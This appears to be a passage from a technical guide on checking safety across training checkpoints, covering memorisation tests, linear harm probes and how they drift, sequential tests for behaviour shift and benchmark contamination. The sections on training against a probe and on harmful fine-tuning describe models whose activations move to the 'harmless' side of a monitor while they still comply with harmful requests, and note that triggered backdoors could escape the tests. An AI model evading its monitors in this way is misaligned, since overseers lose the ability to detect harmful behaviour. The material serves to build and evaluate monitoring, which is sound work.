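Wei and colleagues found something similar with invented biographies. After training on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, their 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail when given most of the text. It did much worse when given only the person's name. At high copy counts, a model trained on paraphrases did better from the name alone than one trained on exact copies. An exact-match test would probably miss much of this memorisation, and removing exact duplicates would leave the paraphrases in the data. For personal information, a checkpoint test should include direct questions as well as passages to complete.

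### Limits, and comparison with released checkpoints

Random canaries are unlike anything people normally write, and the type of canary affects the result. Bordt and Pawelczyk added different kinds of tokens to the ends of planted conversations, then tested how well these conversations could be distinguished from ones the model had never seen. Rare tokens gave a detectable signal even with one or four copies. Random tokens, and tokens to which the model assigned low probability, gave a clear signal only with 16 copies. If a test finds no memorisation, the reason may therefore be that the team chose a weak canary. Carlini and colleagues suggest very unusual canaries for estimating worst-case memorisation and more natural ones for the average case.

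Teams also plant too few texts to rule out a low extraction rate. Even if a test extracts none of 100 canaries, the rate for similar strings could still be as high as 3%. Planting more would narrow this margin, but the planted texts could start to affect one another. Wei and colleagues checked for this by training three models, each with only one category of planted text, and found little interference.

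The largest model in these pre-training experiments has 8 billion weights, and most have 3 billion or fewer. Larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorise it, but developers also train them on more data, so each copy makes up a smaller share of the total. Nobody can tell from these experiments alone how the two effects would balance in a much larger model.

Experiments with planted text confirm earlier findings from released checkpoints that larger models memorise more, that exact greedy matching misses much of what they memorise, and that models best retain what they saw last. The timing experiments also support Lesci and colleagues' view, against the original Pythia paper, that the order of the data matters.

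Most of what Pythia-12B had memorised by the first tested checkpoint stayed memorised to the end of training, but the Hubble model forgot the texts planted in the first quarter of its run. The likely reason is that Wei and colleagues stopped training the model on those texts, while many of the Pythia sequences, or close variants of them, probably kept appearing in the training data. If so, an early positive result is a good predictor of final memorisation for text that recurs, such as a software licence, but a poor one for a document that appears once. Before abandoning a run over such a result, a team should search the remaining training data for more copies, including inexact ones.

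The two kinds of study also give different results for rare passages. Eichin and colleagues found passages that Pythia models had memorised from five or fewer copies, whereas four copies of a Wikipedia passage had no detectable effect on exact completion in the Hubble models. Both results could be right, since Eichin and colleagues looked specifically for memorised passages, and a few may exist even when the average effect is too small to detect. The removal experiments also make it more plausible that some of the rare passages had uncounted near-duplicates.

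## Tracking internal probes for harm across checkpoints

An internal probe needs only a model's activations, so a tester can apply one to a checkpoint that cannot yet write a coherent sentence. But a probe gives a score even for a model that has learned nothing, and the tester has to work out which scores are meaningful.

### Building a probe

A researcher first runs labelled texts, such as 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, through the checkpoint. They record the activations at one layer, usually from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. In a model with 7 billion weights, this total is typically a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. The probe takes one list per text as input, so the researcher uses the last token's list or the average of all the tokens' lists.

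Logistic regression turns these lists into a probe by finding a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. A simpler method subtracts one average from the other:

direction = (mean activations of harmful texts) − (mean activations of harmless texts).

A text's score is then how far its activations lie along this direction. With either method, the researcher tests the probe on texts not used to fit it.

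The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it, but might trigger an alarm with a fixed threshold.

### Refitted and frozen probes

The researcher can refit the probe at each checkpoint, using the same texts and labels. A refitted probe measures whether a linear classifier can separate harmful from harmless texts at that checkpoint. The researcher can also fit a probe once, at a reference checkpoint, and apply it unchanged to the others. This frozen probe measures whether the boundary learned at the reference checkpoint also separates the texts at other checkpoints.

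The two kinds of probe can give opposite results. Suppose a model has only two activations per text. At checkpoint A, two harmful texts have activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two harmless ones have (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The difference between the class means is (4, 0), so the probe scores each text by its first activation and labels it harmful if that activation is positive.

By checkpoint B, training has rotated all the activations by a quarter turn. The harmful texts now lie at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and the harmless ones at (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The second number separates the classes perfectly, and a refitted probe will use it. The frozen probe still uses the first number, which is −1 for one text in each class and 1 for the other, so it does no better than chance.

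Suppose training had instead added 5 to the first number of every text, giving checkpoint C. The scores keep their order, but all four are above zero, so the frozen probe labels every text harmful.

| Measure | A | B (rotated) | C (moved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of refitted probe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC of frozen probe | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy of frozen probe at its old threshold | 100% | 50% | 50% |
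| Cosine similarity to A's direction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance each class mean has moved | 0 | 2.8 | 5 |

The last two rows measure shift directly. Cosine similarity compares the refitted direction with the original one. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The movement of a class mean is the distance between its positions at the two checkpoints.

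Harmful and harmless texts are equally easy to separate at all three checkpoints. A team using only the frozen probe would probably report that the model had lost the concept at B and that harmless texts had become harmful at C.

### How much shift to expect by chance

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten toxicity probes to the 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, each on a different set of 500 texts from the same collection of online comments. The cosine similarity between pairs of probes averaged only 0.25. If a team fitted a probe at each of two checkpoints, using different texts each time, and got a similarity of 0.25, it might conclude that the representation had changed, even though the choice of texts alone could explain the difference.

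Even so, 0.25 is well above the cosine similarity of two random directions, which in 4,096 dimensions is usually within about 0.03 of zero. A team can find its own baseline by fitting two probes at one checkpoint, each on half of the texts, and comparing their directions. Using the same texts at every checkpoint removes much of this noise. The difference between class means is probably steadier than the weights from logistic regression, because it involves only averages.

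AUROC has sampling error too. With 150 harmful and 150 harmless test texts and a true AUROC of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.02, so a change from 0.90 to 0.88 between checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

### Amber's checkpoints

Qian and colleagues fitted probes to all 360 of Amber's released checkpoints for toxicity, truthfulness, privacy, social stereotypes and robustness. The robustness probes had to detect sentences with randomly changed capital letters. For toxicity, they used balanced sets of toxic and harmless ToxiGen statements. They recorded the activations at the last token of each statement, fitted a linear classifier on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for each of the model's 32 layers at every checkpoint, giving 11,520 classifiers per property.

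Probe accuracy rose over the early checkpoints and then fluctuated for the rest of pre-training. It was highest in the middle layers, around the eighteenth. The probes were refitted at each checkpoint, so the results show that activations separate toxic from harmless statements early in training, but not whether the same direction continues to separate them. As with toxicity scores, a limit set from the first few checkpoints would cause a false alarm.

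The representation can keep changing while the accuracy curve is flat. Qian and colleagues also estimated how strongly each layer's activations depend on the label and on the input, using the first layer's activations to represent the input. Both quantities rose at first, then the dependence on the input fell while the dependence on the label kept rising. The first phase was so short that to observe it they had to train a new model from random weights and save checkpoints more often.

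They also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They took the difference between class means from the checkpoint halfway through pre-training and used it to alter AmberChat's activations. A moderate alteration roughly halved the share of toxic text, with almost no effect on perplexity. Directions from checkpoints with more accurate probes also tended to improve AmberChat more. These effects are better evidence than probe accuracy alone, because a direction that only reflected a quirk of the test statements would be unlikely to change what the model writes.

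### High scores from an untrained model

In 2026, researchers posted a similar study of the smaller Olmo 3 model on an online forum. They describe it as exploratory, and it has not been peer reviewed. It covers 39 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the finished assistant. The harmful prompts fell into seven categories, including violence, hate speech, financial crime and privacy violation, each with about 1,000 prompts for fitting and 150 for testing. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probe was the difference between class means at layer 15, which had the highest AUROC in the finished model.

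AUROC was already near 0.9 close to the start of training, when the model could not have learned anything about harm. The probe was probably picking up differences in vocabulary, since even random weights turn different words into different activations. If "steal" appears mostly in the harmful prompts and "summarise" mostly in the harmless ones, the mean activations of the two classes will differ, and a linear probe can separate the prompts even if the model has no concept of harm.

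To test this, the group had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. Early AUROC fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy, it stayed close to its maximum even with random weights, so some other cue must have remained after the rewording.

Sentence structure seems to be one such cue. The group paired harmful prompts with harmless versions that kept the original structure and replaced only the harmful content. With these pairs, the untrained model scored near chance and AUROC rose during training, much as one would expect for a concept the model learns. When the harmless versions also had new phrasing and sentence structure, the early scores were high again.

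As a control, the group shuffled the harmful and harmless labels, fitted a direction to the shuffled labels and tested it against the true ones, repeating this 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, but individual results varied more widely at later checkpoints, where some of these meaningless directions scored far above or below chance. The activations are so well organised by then that a slight imbalance in the shuffled labels can line up with a real difference between the classes.

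These results make the random starting weights a useful baseline for any probe. If a probe scores 0.90 on the untrained model and 0.97 on the finished one, training can account for at most 0.07 of the score. This problem may have affected Qian and colleagues' toxicity probes less, because ToxiGen's harmless statements are about the same minority groups as its toxic ones. Running their probes on a randomly initialised copy of Amber would test this.

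### Shifts that affect every category at once

The group also compared the general harm direction across all the Olmo 3 checkpoints. The directions fell into three blocks: early and middle pre-training, late pre-training up to the base model, and post-training. Within each block, they changed gradually. The largest shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, and it persisted through preference optimisation to the finished model. Uneven spacing between checkpoints could exaggerate some differences, but the boundaries within pre-training fell among evenly spaced checkpoints.

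All seven categories shifted in nearly the same way at the same time. The class means and the mean of the harmless prompts also moved together. This suggests that training was reorganising the activations in general, as in the two-dimensional example, rather than changing anything specific to violence or hate speech.

An alarm from a probe may therefore reflect only a general change in the representation, such as one that follows a change in the data mixture or the start of a new training stage. The harmless texts provide a control. Suppose the mean for the harmful texts moves 3 units along the original direction between two checkpoints. If the mean for the harmless texts moves 2.9 units the same way, nearly all of the movement is general, but if it moves only 0.5, most of the movement is specific to the harmful texts. A frozen probe for an unrelated property, such as whether a text is in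 French, provides a second control. If it degrades at the same checkpoint as the harm probe, the cause is probably general.

The categories remained distinct. Violence stayed close to the general harm direction throughout, while privacy violation was the furthest away, and most of this arrangement formed in the first few thousand steps. A single probe for general harm could therefore miss a change in how the model represents private information. Separate probes for each category would cover it, with little extra computation once the activations are available.

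The Olmo 3 results also suggest when to freeze a probe. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked across pre-training but got worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked at later checkpoints in both stages. Step 80,000 is only about 5% of the way through pre-training, so a team could have a usable reference early. However, the group tested this transfer on the original prompts, where vocabulary alone can produce a high score, so the results may overstate how well the concept of harm transfers.

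### How quickly frozen probes go out of date

Developers often use a frozen probe to monitor a model that they keep updating. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether such probes still work after the updates. Duan fitted four kinds of probe to two finished chat models, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and applied 12 kinds of update to the models. Some updates only quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. The others fine-tuned it by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the original ones. Across different layers and repeated fits, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

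Quantization did little damage. It lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of comparisons, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, and it left nearly one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. The kind of probe also mattered, as these results for all updates combined show:

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change | Share losing 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
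| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |

A small fall in AUROC can come with a larger practical loss. For the harmful-request probe, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the share of harmful texts it caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A team that uses a probe as a gate should therefore track the probe's performance at the threshold the team uses.

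In most cases, the information was still in the activations. Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. He also repaired the frozen probes without labels. He ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In his repair experiment, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

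*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms part of this pattern on related models. It reports that frozen probes on a 3-billion-weight model lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, after small amounts of refusal training. Probes that described each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts lost less than 5 points on average. In the two-dimensional example, such a probe would still work after the quarter turn, because rotating all the texts together leaves the angles between them unchanged.

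These experiments all start from finished models, and a pre-training run changes the weights far more than a small adapter does. Results from probes for properties other than harm suggest that continued training can degrade a frozen probe more than an adapter does. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which can stretch and shift the activations as well as rotate them, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

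Refitting a probe at each checkpoint does not always restore its original score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's score fell to 0.792. Even after refitting, therefore, a linear probe could decode less than before, which accounts for part of the frozen probe's decline.

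A team with saved checkpoints can easily use Duan's repair, because it still has both versions of the model. But the repair's map, fitted to a wide range of texts, will undo any linear change in the activations, so it could hide one that matters for safety. The team should therefore plot the frozen probe's score before and after the repair, and the score of a refitted probe. If only the unrepaired score falls, the likely cause is general drift. If all three fall, the model may be distinguishing the two kinds of text less well.

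### Recognising harm and refusing it

A probe is useful as an early warning only if its score changes along with the model's behaviour. The steering results for Amber are some evidence that the two are linked. Wehner and Fritz also cite work from 2025 as showing that persona vectors (activation directions for character traits) can be used to monitor and control a model's traits. If that holds during fine-tuning, movement along a trait's direction could warn developers of a change in behaviour before they test the model's answers.

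The link is weaker for harmful requests, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at three chat models and compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow the request and mark where the answer should begin.

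When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the formatting tokens they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. So the activations grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

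To distinguish the two directions, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the model normally answered "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect how the model assesses the request, and the refusal direction seems to affect mainly the wording of a refusal.

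Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but its harmfulness score for them hardly changed. Tracking that score across checkpoints would not have shown that the model had become unsafe. They also report similar results for the refusal representation, so adding a refusal probe might not have revealed the problem either.

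This seems to conflict with Duan's finding that fine-tuning often degrades harmfulness probes, but the results may differ because the two studies measured in different places. Duan probed single layers at the last token of the formatted prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal to be encoded. Zhao and colleagues averaged over layers at the end of the request, and their fine-tuning data was narrow.

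The evidence does not show that models always recognise harm internally. When Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score to flag harmful requests that the models had accepted, it caught 94% for Llama 2, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The threshold may have been badly placed for the two newer models, but the strongest evidence for unspoken recognition still comes from a single older model, Llama 2.

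A larger comparison, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), covers 18 pairs of base and post-trained models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights. Probes could already detect harmful requests in the base models, and their AUROC did not systematically rise after post-training.

Post-training changed the internal support for refusing. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words and compared typical refusal words with typical compliance words. They then measured how much each part of the network shifted this balance towards refusal, and whether it did so more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In all 18 pairs, post-training strengthened this effect in the network's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The effect also moved towards later layers. The last quarter of the layers accounted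 for a median of 23% of the MLPs' shift towards refusal in the base models and 64% in the post-trained ones.

This is consistent with the Olmo 3 results. The harm direction shifted most at supervised fine-tuning, so a frozen probe's score could change a lot at that stage. A refitted probe could still score about the same before and after, because the base model's activations already separated the two kinds of request. Neither probe would measure how often the fine-tuned model refuses.

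A harmfulness probe on a pre-training checkpoint tests whether the model recognises harmful requests, so it is closer to a capability benchmark than to a measure of safe behaviour. A falling score might still be worth investigating, since a model that cannot distinguish harmful requests would probably be harder to train to refuse them selectively. Once post-training begins, a team needs to count refusals too. It also needs to place the probe at the same point in the prompt each time. A base model normally gets no formatting tokens, so switching to the chat format can shift the activations by itself.

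### Training against a probe

Some researchers add a probe's score to the training objective, so that the model learns to produce activations that the probe labels harmless. This can make the probe a less reliable measure of harm, because the model can lower the score without changing its behaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an experiment on two chat models that comply with harmful requests, one of which had lost its ability to refuse through an earlier alteration. The researchers penalised each token of the models' answers unless its activations lay safely on the harmless side of a probe's boundary. With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, which means the activations had moved to the harmless side, but a separate judge's harmfulness score for the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

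Updating the probe after every training step worked much better. Harmful compliance fell substantially, and new probes fitted afterwards had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original models' 0.88 and 0.89. However, the models still had not learned to refuse in the ordinary sense, with explicit refusals making up at most 1% of their answers to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text. A team that looked only at the probe and the harmfulness score would miss these problems.

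Wehner and Fritz found a less predictable effect when they trained Gemma 3 to be less toxic. They used preference optimisation, choosing the preferred answers with a text classifier for toxicity, one probe, or ten probes. They then tested two sets of probes that were not used in the training, one fitted before it and one after.

| How they chose the preferred answers | Toxic answers | AUROC, probes fitted before | AUROC, probes fitted after |
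|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of answers were toxic. Training with the text classifier unexpectedly damaged the probes the most, although it used no probe. If the result holds, ordinary safety training can weaken a probe as much as training directly against one. But the result comes from a single run of each method on a very small model, and the toxicity figures come from only 100 prompts, so the differences between 11%, 14% and 15% could easily be chance. Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy.

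They also tried adding the probe's score as a direct penalty while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. When training used a single probe, that probe ended with an AUROC of 0.942, while newly fitted probes reached 0.973. Fine-tuning had made the training probe somewhat less effective, but the model's activations still separated toxic from harmless answers.

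A team that trains against a probe should not use the same probe to test its checkpoints. It can keep some probes out of training, as developers do with held-out benchmarks, and refit others on new labelled texts at each checkpoint.

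## Reading safety scores beside domain losses and small benchmarks

Scores from toxicity tests, memorisation tests and internal probes change from one checkpoint to the next. Some of this change is random, and some has harmless causes that other measurements on the same checkpoints can help identify.

### Sampling error and false alarms

Suppose a team generates one continuation for each of 1,000 prompts, and 4% of the continuations are toxic. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. If the team tests the next checkpoint on a separate sample of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, and the two scores must differ by about 1.7 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A rise from 4% to 5.5% would not be significant, even though it is a relative increase of more than a third.

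The team can also miss a real change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest change that a test would catch 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. In this example, that is about 2.5 points. To catch a one-point rise as reliably, the team would need about 6,700 prompts at each checkpoint.

A 5% test also gives false alarms. If nothing has really changed, about five in 100 comparisons will still appear significant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, two scores would then have to differ by about 3 points, and the team would miss more real changes. It would miss fewer if it instead repeated any comparison that raised an alarm, using new prompts, and acted only if the second result was also significant at 5% and in the same direction.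 Sampling error alone would produce both results in about one in 800 comparisons.

The second result is also a fairer estimate of the size of the change. People notice a score because it is unusually far from normal, and part of that distance is usually luck. Kaplan first tested seven aspects of a chat model's behaviour after harmful fine-tuning, then wrote new questions for the two that had moved most. The score for one of these, whether the model turns down power and resources it doesn't need, fell by about 18 points on the first questions and 12 on the new ones.

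To check its standard errors, a team can test one checkpoint twice and compare the results as if they came from two. Any difference must be noise. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of them, as one would expect by chance. If it had excluded zero in ten, the standard errors would have been too small. A common cause of standard errors that are too small is counting related answers as independent. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings, so he treats the six answers as one unit when he computes the error. A toxicity test with 25 continuations per prompt needs to treat each prompt's continuations as one unit too.

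### Using the same prompts twice

A team can detect smaller changes by giving both checkpoints the same prompts. Suppose the results for 1,000 prompts are as follows:

| | Toxic at second checkpoint | Not toxic at second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic at first checkpoint | 34 | 6 |
| Not toxic at first checkpoint | 18 | 942 |

The toxic share has risen from 4.0% to 5.2%. Both checkpoints were tested on the same prompts, and the result changed for only 24 of them, with 18 becoming toxic and 6 ceasing to be. The standard error of the difference is about √24 prompts, or 0.5 points, so the rise of 1.2 points is about 2.4 standard errors and passes the test. With separate samples, the same rise would fall well short of the 1.7 points needed.

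Pairing helps less if a model's answers vary a lot between attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers to each question can greatly reduce the total noise.

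In the example with 4% toxic text, suppose the chance of toxic text varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Prediction noise then accounts for about three-quarters of the variance. Sampling 25 continuations per prompt instead of one reduces the standard error of the toxic fraction from 0.62 to 0.33 points, and reusing the prompts at the next checkpoint removes much of the remaining error from the comparison between checkpoints.

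### Variation between neighbouring checkpoints

More prompts can't remove the variation that comes from training itself. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model. Its accuracy on ARC Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science benchmark, varied over a range of 1.7 points, although every checkpoint answered the same questions.

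They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, and its signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models. They divide both by the average score, then divide signal by noise. To check this measure of noise, they trained 20 more models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more across these models also varied more across the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A team can therefore roughly estimate a benchmark's noise from checkpoints it already has.

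Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio also tended to be more reliable for choosing training data. Heineman and colleagues compared models trained on 25 datasets and measured how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as larger ones. This share, called decision accuracy, correlated with the ratio at 0.79.

They improved the ratio most by scoring with bits per byte instead of counting correct answers. Bits per byte is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes.

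| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

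Small models were little better than chance at ranking datasets for mathematics when judged by the usual scores. A team that includes GSM8K in its minimum set of checkpoint tests would therefore benefit from computing bits per byte as well.

A microbenchmark can be more reliable than the benchmark it comes from if the team picks its parts by signal-to-noise ratio. MMLU has 57 subjects, and the 16 with the highest ratios worked better together than all 57. Ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

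All 30 benchmarks in the study test knowledge, mathematics or code, so each team still has to measure the noise in a toxicity score. The last ten checkpoints of an earlier run would give a first estimate. To measure the signal, the team could briefly continue training one checkpoint on a known amount of toxic text and see how much the score changes.

Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints is easy to apply to safety tests. Heineman and colleagues found that it raised decision accuracy for their 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. If a team compares the average of five checkpoints before a suspected change with the average of five after it, and the scores fluctuate independently, the threshold of 1.7 points falls to about 0.8. But averaging delays detection, because a two-point jump raises a five-checkpoint average by only 0.4 points at first.

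### A test that allows repeated looks

A team that is unsure about a result will want to generate more text and look again. With an ordinary test, each extra look is another chance of a false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* offers a sequential test, which lets the tester look after every batch. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a baseline model, a new model, and a tolerance ε for differences too small to matter.
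2. Both models complete the same batch of prompts, and a scorer such as Perspective API rates each completion from 0 to 1.
3. A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. The tester trains it on earlier batches to give higher numbers to the baseline's scores than to the new model's.
4. The tester keeps a running total, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by this factor for every prompt:

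   (1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

5. If the total reaches 20, the tester concludes that the behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance. Otherwise, the tester retrains the network on all the scores so far and runs another batch.

The total behaves like a gambler's winnings and tends to grow if the network has found a real difference between the models. The test defines the distance between two models as the largest average difference in φ that any network of the permitted kind could find. If that distance is no more than ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. The total then can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the total instead grew by a steady 1% per prompt, it would reach 20 after about 300 prompts.

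*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* reports results for ten corrupted checkpoints each of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, made by fine-tuning on 50,000 unsafe answers. The researchers compared each checkpoint with its original 48 times, using batches of 100 prompts up to a limit of 2,000. For the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of attempts. It typically needed hundreds of prompts, and fewer for checkpoints that differed more from the original. When both sets of text came from the same original model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

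They also compared the sequential test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, repeated after every batch. The repeated test had a false alarm rate of 8.3% for two of the three models. Each rate comes from only 24 trials, so 8.3% is two false alarms. The mathematical argument is better evidence for the sequential test than this comparison is.

Setting the tolerance takes some judgement. In one experiment, the researchers set it to 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, and the test flagged all five models at that tolerance. The model trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 that someone had trained to refuse less.

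The researchers did not apply the test to pre-training, where almost everything about a model changes. With the tolerance ε set to zero, a comparison between distant checkpoints would nearly always raise an alarm. A team could set ε to the usual distance between neighbouring checkpoints in a healthy run, but small steps within that tolerance could still add up to a large change. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed earlier one would catch that.

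The 5% limit applies to one pair of models. For 100 pairs, the team could raise the stopping total from 20 to 2,000, which would take about two and a half times as many prompts if the total grew at the same rate. The test also detects only behaviour that the prompts bring out, so it would probably miss a backdoor that needs a special trigger. It allows only a single tolerance for several behaviours together, so the researchers suggest running parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction to set a separate tolerance for each.

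### Slicing the loss

Once a change in a safety score has passed such a test, domain losses help narrow down its cause. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures separately how well models predict text from 546 domains of English and code. Models trained only on Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, had unusual gaps in how well they predicted many of these domains. The most common strings in the vocabulary also accounted for most of the loss, so a slur or a surname that appears once in 10,000 tokens would hardly affect the average.

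Averages can hide changes in behaviour too. In Kaplan's first run, two of the seven aspects of behaviour changed, but the overall score did not.

But each extra slice adds another comparison. If a team tested all 546 domains at the 5% level, it would get about 27 false alarms at every checkpoint. It is better to choose a few slices in advance, such as encyclopedia articles, harmless forum posts and toxic posts from the same forums, and to use the others only to investigate an alarm.

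### Case one: toxicity rises and web loss falls

Suppose the toxic fraction rises from 2.0% to 3.2% while the loss on web pages falls from 2.60 to 2.55. The model may be writing more coherent text, some of which is toxic. Alternatively, the data may have changed, because the developers added forum posts or a filter stopped working. The chosen slices would show different patterns in each case, as in these invented changes in loss:

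| Slice | Better at all text | More forum posts in the data | Filter failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmless forum posts | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Toxic forum posts | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Real patterns will be less clear, and two causes can operate at once. To separate them, the team can return to the last checkpoint before toxicity rose and train two short branches, one on the old data mixture and one on the new. If toxicity rises equally in both, the new mixture is not the cause. If it rises only with the new mixture, the team should inspect what was added. Measuring the fraction of coherent continuations that are toxic gives a quicker but less certain answer.

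### Case two: toxicity falls and general losses rise

Suppose the toxic fraction falls from 3.0% to 1.2%, and the losses on web pages, books and code all rise by about 0.3. A gate based only on toxicity would pass this checkpoint, but the model may have started producing broken text. Or the developers may have moved to cleaner data, which reduced toxicity and made the model temporarily worse at predicting everything else.

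To tell whether a fall in toxicity came from cleaner training data or from damage to the model, evaluators can read the continuations, count repeated phrases, and compare the probabilities of matched toxic and harmless endings. If the output is broken and the toxic endings are as likely as before relative to the harmless ones, the fall came from the damage. If the text is fluent and the toxic endings have become relatively less likely, the cleaner data is a better explanation.

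Before either check, the team should rerun the previous checkpoint with the current testing code. An error in how the code loads the weights or splits the text into tokens could raise every loss at once, even if the model had not got worse.

### Case three: memorisation and a benchmark rise together

Suppose a developer repeats part of the training data, and the extraction rate then rises from 1.0% to 1.6% and the GSM8K score from 40% to 48%. The model may have learned from good mathematics in the repeated data and also memorised unrelated text in it. Or the repeated data may contain GSM8K questions, which is called contamination.

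Experiments that plant test questions in the training data show how much contamination can inflate scores. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's 1.5-billion-parameter model, four copies of each question raised the benchmark score by about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) planted the test questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that the score rose sharply at around 100 copies. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect in both studies, substantially so in Bordt and Pawelczyk's. A checkpoint saved soon after the repeated data could therefore show a larger false gain than the finished model.

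Contamination during fine-tuning needs fewer copies to raise benchmark scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples.

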